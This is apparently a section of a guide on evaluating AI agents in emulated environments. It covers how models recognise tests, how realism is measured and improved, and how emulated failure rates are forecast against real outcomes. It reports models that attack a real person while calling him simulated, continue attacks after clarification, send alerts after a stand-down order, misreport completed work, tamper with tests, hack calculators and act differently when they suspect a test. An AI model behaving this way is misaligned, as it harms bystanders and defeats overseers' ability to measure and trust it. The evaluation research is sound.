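A test can mislead if the target realizes it is in one, even when real code makes the reply to every deletion correct. The target may behave better than usual because it expects someone to judge its conduct, or more recklessly because it believes that nothing it deletes exists. An evaluator needs to distinguish these two beliefs. *Evaluation awareness* is the target's recognition that someone is testing it. *Simulation awareness* is its belief that its surroundings or tool results are fabricated.

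In the disk-space test, evaluation awareness might lead the target to ask the operator before deleting the archive, although it wouldn't normally ask. Simulation awareness might lead it to delete the archive without checking the job schedule. The two often occur together but don't have to, since a practice server is simulated without being a test of conduct, and a test can run on real machines.

### Measures of awareness

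The simplest measure is *verbalised awareness*, the share of runs in which the target's reasoning or messages mention that it may be in a test. This is a lower bound on how often the target suspects a test, because it can suspect one without mentioning it. The measure also depends on how much the target writes. In Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of runs without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it.

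A judge model usually searches the transcripts for such remarks, and a weak judge misses many of them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores with one person's ratings of 65 transcripts. Claude Opus 5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings when it scored awareness alone, and 0.76 when it scored awareness along with Petri's other dimensions in a single call. GPT-5.4's correlations were 0.25 and 0.16. At least one judge had flagged each of the 65 transcripts beforehand, so the comparison cannot show how many transcripts contained awareness that every judge missed.

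Rollback can also hide awareness. If the auditor returns to an earlier point whenever the target mentions a test, the final branch will contain no such remark, even if the target still suspects one. Souly, Kirk and colleagues therefore count remarks in the final branch, in any branch, and on average over all branches. The any-branch figure is the one to report for a safety test.

In *direct questioning*, the evaluator asks the target after the run whether the conversation was a test or real use. This measures what the target can work out when prompted, which may be more than it noticed by itself. It also produces false alarms. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes rated real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code as tests, with high confidence. The evaluator should ask the target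 the same question about real transcripts before drawing conclusions from its answers.

The *realism win rate* does not require a well-calibrated answer. It is the share of pairs in which a judge model picks the test transcript as the real one. OpenAI's discriminator test uses a similar win rate, but here the real transcript usually comes from an unrelated session. For example, if the evaluator pairs a disk-space run with 25 real maintenance sessions and the judge picks the emulated run as real in 6 of the pairs, the win rate is 24%.

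| Measure | What the evaluator counts | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised awareness | Runs in which the target mentions a test | Lower bound on awareness |
| Direct questioning | Runs that the target calls a test when asked | Tends to be too high, and needs real sessions for comparison |
| Realism win rate | Pairs in which the judge takes the test for real use | A low rate shows that the model could notice, which is closer to an upper bound on awareness |

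None of these bounds is strict. The judge in a win-rate comparison may rely on a difference in topic or length that the target would never have noticed during the run. A stronger judge may also spot differences that a weaker one misses. Ahlqvist and colleagues use the target model as the judge, so their comparison at least measures the abilities of the right model.

### How far ordinary tests are from real use

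OpenAI has measured the gap between tests and real traffic for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues compared ordinary ChatGPT conversations, reruns of conversations from that traffic, and conventional tests of alignment, coding and mathematics. They measured detection, verbalised awareness and "metagaming" (reasoning about the oversight process).

| Measure | Real traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
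| Detector calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Target mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

In the reruns, every rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic. The detector, a separate GPT-5.2 call, seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Its false alarms in real traffic mostly came from users who were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

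The close match in the reruns shows how well real context prevents suspicion, but it is weak evidence about emulators. Each rerun added one new reply to a real chat, so nearly everything the tested model read was genuine. An emulator writes most of what the tested model reads, so the model has far more chances to notice something fake.

### Giving the auditor real prompts, tools and code

Petri's auditor normally invents the target's system prompt, tools and codebase. Kissane and colleagues let it copy or adapt real ones. In five scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug without changing the tests, and they checked whether it would tamper with a test that was impossible to pass. They ran ten audits per scenario and compared each with 25 real Claude Code sessions.

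The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge, also Sonnet 4.5, flagged code as "too clean" less often but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often. The researchers suggest that the auditor had more trouble keeping track of the richer environments. This kind of realism therefore makes a stored state more important, because the emulator has more facts to keep consistent.

Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests about as often in the realistic audits as in the others. The researchers consider this result preliminary because a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is in a test or in real use.

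Better material helps less when the scenario itself looks like a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues call awareness that comes from the scenario *task-driven* and awareness that comes from implausible users or tool replies *environment-driven*. To separate the two, they ran ordinary tasks from their own Claude Code use through their emulated environment. The model that was best at telling the runs apart, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, identified the emulated run in only 62% of pairs. Every model picked out the emulated runs more easily in scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

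Kissane and colleagues found the same limit with a scenario in which the target learns that it will be shut down and could prevent this. Even with real prompts and tools, the scenario's win rate against a mix of real conversations was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Real conversations about harmful subjects also lost to ordinary real conversations, so 50% is an unfair goal for such a scenario. An evaluator can find a fairer goal by pairing real high-stakes transcripts with the same reference set and measuring how often they win.

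Suspicion caused by the task itself distorts the results less if the target would be given the same task in real use, since it would be just as suspicious there. The disk-space test has this advantage because deleting old volumes is ordinary work.

The plot of a run can reveal that it is a test even when each message is convincing. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes audits in which the auditor could get user messages from a model that imitates real users. The win rate of the opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, but full transcripts were no more realistic than before. The judge still objected to the harmful subject and to how neatly the conversation built up to it. An evaluator who plants one suspicious archive on an otherwise empty server has the same problem, because a real maintenance session contains many details that turn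 out not to matter.

### Letting the target criticise the emulator

Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and used the target model to improve the emulation, a method they call *critique refinement*. At every turn of the audit, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a separate instance of the target explains what makes the draft look like a test. The auditor revises the draft, and another instance of the target chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main setting, four drafts go through two rounds of revision each in parallel, and a knockout tournament then selects one.

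They also tested Dish, the Petri add-on that runs the target model inside a real coding product. They ran critique refinement on 149 of Petri's scenarios, and Dish on 12 coding scenarios and 12 rephrased versions of them. The figures are realism win rates, with each target as its own judge.

| Target | Petri alone, 149 scenarios | With critique refinement | Petri alone, coding scenarios | With Dish |
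|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The relative gains are large, but the rates are still low. Even after refinement, Opus 4.8 picked the real transcript in 93 of 100 pairs. In the coding scenarios, combining Dish with a simpler form of critique refinement gave the highest rate for every target, but GPT-5.5 reached only 9%. With so few scenarios, the gains from Dish alone were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

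GPT-5.5 also shows why verbalised awareness is not a sufficient measure on its own. It hardly ever mentioned a test, even in the unmodified audits, yet it could recognise the emulation in 99 pairs out of 100. An evaluator who searched only its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the emulation was convincing.

Refinement also makes audits drift from their purpose. A judge scored how faithfully the auditor carried out each scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and fell less for the other targets. In a follow-up on ten scenarios, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and the score recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 had taken the scenario's specific goal into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Realism still improved in scenarios where the audit stayed close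 to its purpose, so drift does not explain the gains.

The loss is serious when a test depends on a planted hazard. Suppose one draft of the job schedule includes a payroll job that reads from the archive, and another lists only routine backups. The second may look more ordinary, so the selection could remove the payroll job that the test depends on. The evaluator can prevent this by having a program supply every sign of the hazard and letting the model revise only the text around it. Using the target as critic may also carry its blind spots into the environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues also mention the risk that the target could collude with itself to weaken the audit, though they saw no sign of it.

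The researchers started audits from the first user messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session, to measure the gap that remains when the task itself does not reveal the test. Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points, and Dish raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of four targets. Combining them did not consistently beat the better method alone. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the win rate stayed below 20% even with the best single method. The tasks were ordinary, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from the emulated environment.

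This is worse than the 62% detection rate that Souly, Kirk and colleagues measured with older models. The set-ups differ, but newer models are probably also better at recognising emulation. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a win rate measured on one target applies to another.

### Why more realism can raise or lower the failure count

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that making audits more realistic does not always reveal more misconduct. After critique refinement, the judge's score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. This suggests that evaluation awareness does not only make models behave better.

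The audits had changed in the same way for every target, becoming longer and more gradual, with less pressure on the target and less obvious harm. The targets differed in what they tend to do wrong. In the unmodified audits, many of GPT-5.5's worst scores came from drastic steps that nobody had requested. In one, it monitored emissions at a power station and found evidence of false reports to the regulator. It sent an external alert, then sent a second one after being ordered to stand down. In the refined version, no emission limit had been exceeded and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 sent one authorised alert and left the question of reporting to management. The refined audit did not recreate the situation that had provoked the earlier alerts, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would now act with restraint in that situation.

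The Claude models did worse because the refined audits gave them subtler ways to fail. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work, and the number of its transcripts with a high score for this behaviour rose from 4 to 19. Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work in long runs. It told one director that a compliance notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file.

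Making the tests more realistic had therefore changed the tests themselves as well as the targets' suspicions, so the change in score does not isolate the effect of awareness. Anthropic saw a related effect in Petri 2.0, which added a filter for implausible auditor actions and rewrote many scenarios. Together, the two changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that this was likely because the opportunities for misconduct now came later and among routine material, so some targets overlooked them.

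Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a stronger result by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, whose system Gram runs similar audits on agents built on Google's Gemini models. By their account, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. The earlier audits may therefore have provoked most of the sabotage. But the account gives only the combined effect of the two changes, and fewer nudges could lower the rate even if the agents were just as suspicious. An evaluator would also see a near-zero rate if the agents had stopped noticing opportunities for sabotage.

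She can tell these explanations apart by recording, for each run, whether the target read the sign of the hazard before it acted. Suppose the target makes a bad deletion in 30 of 100 runs of the unmodified disk-space test and in 9 of 100 runs of the realistic version. If it opened the job schedule in 90 of the first 100 runs but only 25 of the second, she should compare only the runs in which it opened the schedule. If all the bad deletions came after the target had read the schedule, the rates in those runs are 33% and 36%, and the apparent improvement disappears.

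### A real person whom the model called simulated

Models also mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise for the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of an outside software project, a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas" and stated that they were simulated.

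In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how far this belief explained the attack. They had a model summarise the work up to a point just before a harmful step, which is how agents on long tasks normally free up context space. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real human and the internet was real. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, with an internal version of Petri writing the tool replies. In separate runs, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

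Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack when it resumed the task in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 clarifications. When they then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If a sincere mistake about the maintainer had caused the attack, the clarifications should have stopped it much sooner.

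The researchers also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human developers keep one. Some answers treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewards conclusions that let a model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they lack details of the training.

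Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) also often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

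The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of this replay because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the conclusions. The same concern applies to some degree to every model in the replay. The tool replies were emulated, so a model that doubted the clarifications would have been right.

### One hundred emulated scenarios

The Institute then checked whether the behaviour went beyond one incident. It generated 100 scenarios in which a model works on a cybersecurity exercise, with a list of systems it may attack and a record of earlier failed attempts. Opus 5 acted as Petri's auditor and wrote all the tool replies. The Institute tested eight models on them and counted how often each attempted the last stage of an attack on an outside party. It also searched the models' reasoning for statements that tool results were fabricated.

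| Model | Attempted the last stage | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Not all of the low attack rates reflect restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, they mainly cited a practical obstacle in their reasoning. In an emulated sandbox, the emulator generates those obstacles, so a more permissive emulator might have led to more attacks. Opus 4.8 also ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short. The other five models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

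GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret for a different reason. Of its 300 runs, about 96 contained an attempt at the last stage, and only about 33 contained no statement that tool results were fabricated. At least about 63 of the 96 runs with an attempt, or two thirds, therefore also contained such a statement. The statement may have come after the attempt in some of them, but the runs without such a statement are too few to give a reliable rate.

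This was after considerable work on the emulation. In September, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had described an earlier version of the test with the same problem. They gave the auditor simple tools for things it got wrong, such as hashes (fixed-length fingerprints of files). They also told it to watch for when the target spotted an error, so that it could roll back and correct the reply, and gave it extra turns to do so. They found that searching full transcripts sometimes missed Astra's remarks about simulation, because its reasoning reads differently from that of earlier models. Checking each message separately worked better.

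Some of the errors Astra pointed out were real, including a bug in an emulated web page, but others were not. For example, Astra called one hash synthetic because it had 63 characters, when the hash had 64. An evaluator should check each claim against the transcript so that she can repair any real faults in the emulator. A false claim suggests that the target was mistaken or was looking for an excuse.

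### Which way awareness distorts the result

Simulation awareness can make a test overstate the risk. If Astra attacked because it correctly concluded that nobody was there, it might not attack a real person. But evaluation awareness can make a test understate the risk, because a target that expects to be judged may behave better than it would in real use.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, gives an example of the second effect. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash voiced suspicion of a test, it acted unsafely in 24% of episodes, compared with 39% of the rest. Two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. If *a* is the share of runs with awareness, *r₁* the unsafe rate in those runs and *r₀* the rate in the others, the test measures

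*R = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀*.

If the model had been aware in half the runs, the measured rate would have been 31.5%, although its rate without suspicion was 39%. An evaluator can use the formula to see how much awareness could matter, but not to correct her result, because an obvious hazard may cause both the suspicion and the caution. The model may also have been suspicious in some of the runs counted as unaware without writing it down.

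The same difficulty has a larger effect in the scenario study. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and their attack rates were close to zero. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

Evaluation awareness does not always improve behaviour, however. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then guessed that it was expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such misconduct comes from sycophancy, a tendency to give researchers what they seem to expect. In its experiments, models still suspected a test and misbehaved after their instructions said that they were deployed,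 so telling the target that the situation is real is no remedy. If this explanation is right, a scenario that makes its purpose obvious can produce misconduct as well as hide it.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against discarding every run in which the target doubted its surroundings, mainly because of the July incident. In that incident, Mythos 5 said its victim was simulated when it was real. If the same transcript had come from an emulated test, the statement would have been true, and a strict filter would have discarded a correct warning about the model's behavior. They also cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in its real internal traffic. At that rate, 100,000 agent runs on real systems would include about 760 in which the agent doubted that its surroundings were real.

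The September report gives two further reasons. First, attacking a party outside the permitted list violates the instructions whether or not the party exists. Second, belief in a simulation does not explain all of Astra's conduct, since it sometimes described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and attacked it anyway. On the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct, adding one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope cut the attempts from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The extra sentence did not make the emulation more convincing, so Astra's reading of its instructions must have mattered a great deal.

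If a model misbehaves while suspecting it is in a simulation, this is good evidence that it can fail in this way but says little about how often it will. In the disk-space test, a target that writes "these volumes are probably mock data" and deletes the archive has shown that it will act on a guess without checking it. The evaluator should keep the run, record the guess, and repeat the scenario with the volumes on a disposable real server. If the target makes the same guess there and deletes the archive, the guess is false and a flaw in the emulation cannot explain the deletion.

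## Comparing emulated results with real outcomes

Repeating a scenario on a disposable server checks one situation at a time. To find out whether failure rates in emulated tests predict those in real use, an evaluator has to compare the two. She first records a forecast based on the emulated test and the exact method she will use to measure the outcome. Then she measures the real rate without changing either. If she fixes nothing in advance, she can explain away a wrong forecast by blaming a strict judge or an unusual week.

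OpenAI's study of simulated deployment is the largest published check of this kind. Its ChatGPT part forecasts single replies in ordinary conversations rather than long runs with emulated tools, but it still shows how much an inaccurate simulated environment can distort a forecast and how to find the cause.

### Forecasts for a new ChatGPT model

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used each new model to regenerate only the last reply in conversations with its predecessor. Grader models with fixed prompts then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the same graders counted the same misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

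Using the same graders for emulated and real results keeps the comparison fair, but lies that the graders tend to overlook will be missing from both counts. A good match therefore supports the accuracy of the simulation but doesn't show how accurate the graders are.

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in its safety reports, and it covers nine categories of disallowed content. The second forecast assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

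The simulation did well at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three releases after GPT-5, 13 disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts test set did so for 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the test set, so it could not show a change. Only four of the 13 changes belong to GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts without knowing the outcome. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two.

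Predicting the size of the rates was harder. If the forecast is *p* and graders find *K* bad replies among *N* real ones, the score is

*−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N*.

Lower scores are better, and a forecast close to zero scores very badly if the behaviour then occurs. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its mean score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in a test for an improvement). Nine of the 20 rates had changed by less than a factor of 1.5, which makes the assumption of no change hard to improve on. In eight of the other 11 categories, the simulation came closer to the real rate than that assumption did.

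The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies. The first three rows account for about 90% of the difference in the mean score, so that result depends on very few categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
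| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The largest errors were underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind. Five of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two, and none was too high by more than a factor of about 1.5.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in their analysis, one in the Challenging Prompts forecasts and one in a GPT-5.2 rate, both of which had favoured the simulation. The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in 7 of 9 categories in the March forecasts (*p* = 0.13), 8 in the April forecasts (*p* = 0.006), and 6 after the corrections (*p* =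 0.047). The researchers published all three versions, so readers can see how much the result depends on details of the analysis and why it matters to register forecasts early.

### The largest miss

Calculator hacking is a form of cheating that OpenAI first saw in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do a calculation and behaves as though it had searched the web, presumably because training rewarded searches. The simulation of GPT-5.4 produced this behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. In a sample of 700,000 replies, about the size of the one used for GPT-5.4, these rates correspond to 12 cases and nearly 250.

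The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and wrong about the direction of change. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, and the simulation predicted that the problem would nearly disappear, but it tripled. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of three.

A retrospective analysis of the GPT-5.1 release showed that an automated search of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the model reached the public. A simulation can therefore reveal a failure and still give a badly wrong rate for it in a later model.

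### Error from the environment and error from the conversations

A forecast made this way can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things than they did with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running one more simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own real use.

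Write *r(5.4)* for GPT-5.4's real rate, *r(5.4→5.2)* for its simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2, and *r(5.4→5.4)* for its simulated rate on its own. Then

*r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]*.

The first factor on the right compares two simulations that differ only in the conversations. The second compares a simulation with real use on the same kind of conversations, so it isolates the effect of the environment. Errors in the two factors can offset each other. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is only 25% too low, although each factor is off by 50%.

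In the categories with the largest errors, most of the error came from the environment. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so by that estimate the environment alone made the simulated rate at least eight times too low (21 divided by 2.5), and a faithful environment would have led to a forecast of at least 14 per 100,000. The estimate assumes that older conversations would have the same effect in a better environment, which nobody has tested.

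Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was a mismatched sampling pipeline, in which the software generating the simulated replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this. The factor of 21 should not be read as the error of a language model emulating tools, because the suspected cause lies elsewhere. But the case shows how much an unfaithful environment can distort results even when the prompts are real and the model under test is the same one people will use.

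The choice of conversations also matters, though less. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private records with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. So an outside evaluator without access to company logs can still get a rough forecast for chat, but there is no evidence yet that this works for agents.

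In most categories, real rates also varied more from week to week within a single release than from one release to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts system prompts during a release. An evaluator should therefore take the real sample from the same weeks as the tasks being emulated.

If the company already uses an agent, she can separate the errors in the same way. Say the current agent makes a harmful deletion in 0.8% of its real cleanup tasks, but in only 0.3% when it repeats those tasks in the emulator. Because the agent and tasks are the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. If a new agent fails in 0.2% of the emulated tasks, she can scale that up by the same ratio and forecast a failure rate of about 0.5% on real tasks.

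The scaling assumes that the emulator hides the same share of both agents' failures. That would be false if, for instance, the old agent refers to volumes by name, the new one refers to them by position, and the emulator does not renumber the list after a deletion. The emulator would then hide only the new agent's mistakes.

### Forecasts since then

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both cancel out. It forecasts, for example, that the new model will produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer cases of misrepresenting what it has completed.

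To measure the environment error, OpenAI reran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. In several misaligned categories, the error was larger than chance would explain. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT contained no calculator hacking. Because simulation had missed this behaviour before, its absence is reassuring only if the repaired simulation can produce it at all. OpenAI could check this by running GPT-5.4 through the repaired simulation.

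The previous forecasts have not been properly checked against real outcomes. OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 in April, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with the real rates infeasible. This is a practical obstacle to the approach, because developers have good reason to keep improving an emulator, and each improvement makes the old forecasts harder to test. Keeping a frozen copy of the emulator and the judge until the outcomes are known would solve the problem with little effort.

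The GPT-5.6 card makes a looser comparison for coding agents. A simulation in which a language model wrote the tool replies indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take severe actions that users would object to. OpenAI reports increases "of similar magnitude" in its monitoring of real internal use. This comparison concerns a new model, whereas the earlier match between emulated and real rates came from GPT-5.4 rerunning its own coding conversations. But the card does not give the two sets of rates side by side, and the simulation was only partly a forecast because some of its tasks came from internal use of a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

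In September, OpenAI forecast that GPT-6 Astra would improve on GPT-5.6 Sol. On simulated coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as severe, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for Sol. With counts this small, sampling error alone means the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this awareness could make Astra look safer than it is. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

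### Correcting a large emulated sample with a small real one

An evaluator with no deployed agent and no company logs can still use real outcomes. She runs most of her scenarios only in the emulator, where runs cost less, and a small random sample both in the emulator and on a real system. She uses the differences between the paired runs to estimate the emulator's error, then corrects the results from the larger sample accordingly.

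*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a statistical method of the same name for cases where real measurements are scarce and a machine-learning system can predict the rest, as in protein research or astronomy. The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the predictions were made, so the predictor can be an emulator with unknown faults. *PERRY* (2025) applies the idea to a related problem, evaluating a decision-making policy with the help of auxiliary data.

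Let *m* be the emulated failure rate in the large sample, and let *mₚ* and *yₚ* be the emulated and real rates in the paired one. The corrected rate is

*m + (yₚ − mₚ)*.

Suppose the target fails in 2% of 2,000 emulated scenarios. In 100 scenarios run both in the emulator and on the real system, it fails in 3% and 7% respectively. Adding that difference to the emulated rate gives a corrected estimate of 2% + (7% − 3%) = 6%. The emulated results alone would have given an interval of 1.4% to 2.6%, which is probably too low.

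The 100 real runs alone give an estimated rate of 7%. The paired scenarios were slightly harder than average, since their emulated rate was 3% compared with 2% overall, so the formula lowers the estimate by one point, to 6%. Nearly all the information about the rate comes from the real runs, and the 2,000 emulated runs only adjust the estimate.

The emulated runs help more when they fail in the same scenarios as the real ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately the variance of the emulated outcomes divided by 2,000, plus the variance of the paired differences (real minus emulated) divided by 100. The emulator showed three failures and the real system seven. The table gives the 95% interval for each possible number of scenarios in which both failed.

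| Emulated failures that were also real | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 6% | 2.1% to 9.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 6% | 1.2% to 10.8% |
| 1 of 3 | 6% | 0.5% to 11.5% |
| 0 of 3 | 6% | 0% to 12.2% |
| Real runs alone | 7% | 2.0% to 12.0% |

The interval is about a fifth narrower than the one from the real runs alone when there is full overlap, but wider when there is one match or none. In the latter case, the evaluator would have done better to use only the real runs.

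The refinement in *PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by multiplying the emulated rates by a weight, *λ*, chosen from the data. The estimate becomes *yₚ − λ(mₚ − m)*, which uses only the real runs at *λ* = 0 and applies the full correction at *λ* = 1. In the example, the best weight is about 0.9 if all three emulated failures were real and almost zero if none were. With the best weight, the estimate falls between 6% and 7%.

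Random variation in an agent's behaviour makes emulated and real outcomes match less often, even if the emulator is perfect. The agent may delete an archive in one run and ask first in the next. The evaluator can account for this by running each scenario ten times in the emulator and using the share of failures as the prediction, instead of a yes or no.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many real measurements such a study needs with a given set of predictions. If the predictions carry no information, the formulas reduce to the ordinary ones. In the example with full overlap, an interval of two points either side would take about 410 paired scenarios, a third fewer than the roughly 625 real runs needed without an emulator. Even an unlimited supply of emulated scenarios would only lower the 410 to about 370.

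The correction's conditions are easy to break in practice. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a guide to the method, the result remains valid when the predictions are poor, but not when they were fitted to the same data used for the correction. If an evaluator adjusts her emulator until it agrees with the real system on the 100 paired scenarios, the difference between the two will be smaller there than on other scenarios, so she has to tune it on scenarios outside that set.

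The scenarios that a tester runs both in the emulator and on a real system must be chosen at random. If she picks only those for which a real system is easy to build, she will leave out harder ones, such as those with a payroll job on another machine, and the correction to the emulated results will hold only for the simple cases.

The formula can also understate uncertainty when the sample is small. If the emulated and real outcomes agreed in all 100 pairs, it would give no uncertainty for the correction, although an emulator that is wrong in 3% of scenarios has a 5% chance of producing such a result. The normal approximation behind the intervals in the table is rough when only a few pairs differ.

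The corrected 6% is a rate for scenarios that contain a hazard, so the evaluator has to convert it before comparing it with real use. If one real cleanup in 200 involves a hidden dependency, she should expect harm in 3 of every 10,000 cleanups. Any count from zero to seven in 10,000 cleanups would fit that forecast, so a comparison of that size is a weak test. Even with hundreds of thousands of replies, OpenAI states that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

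### What the real runs involve

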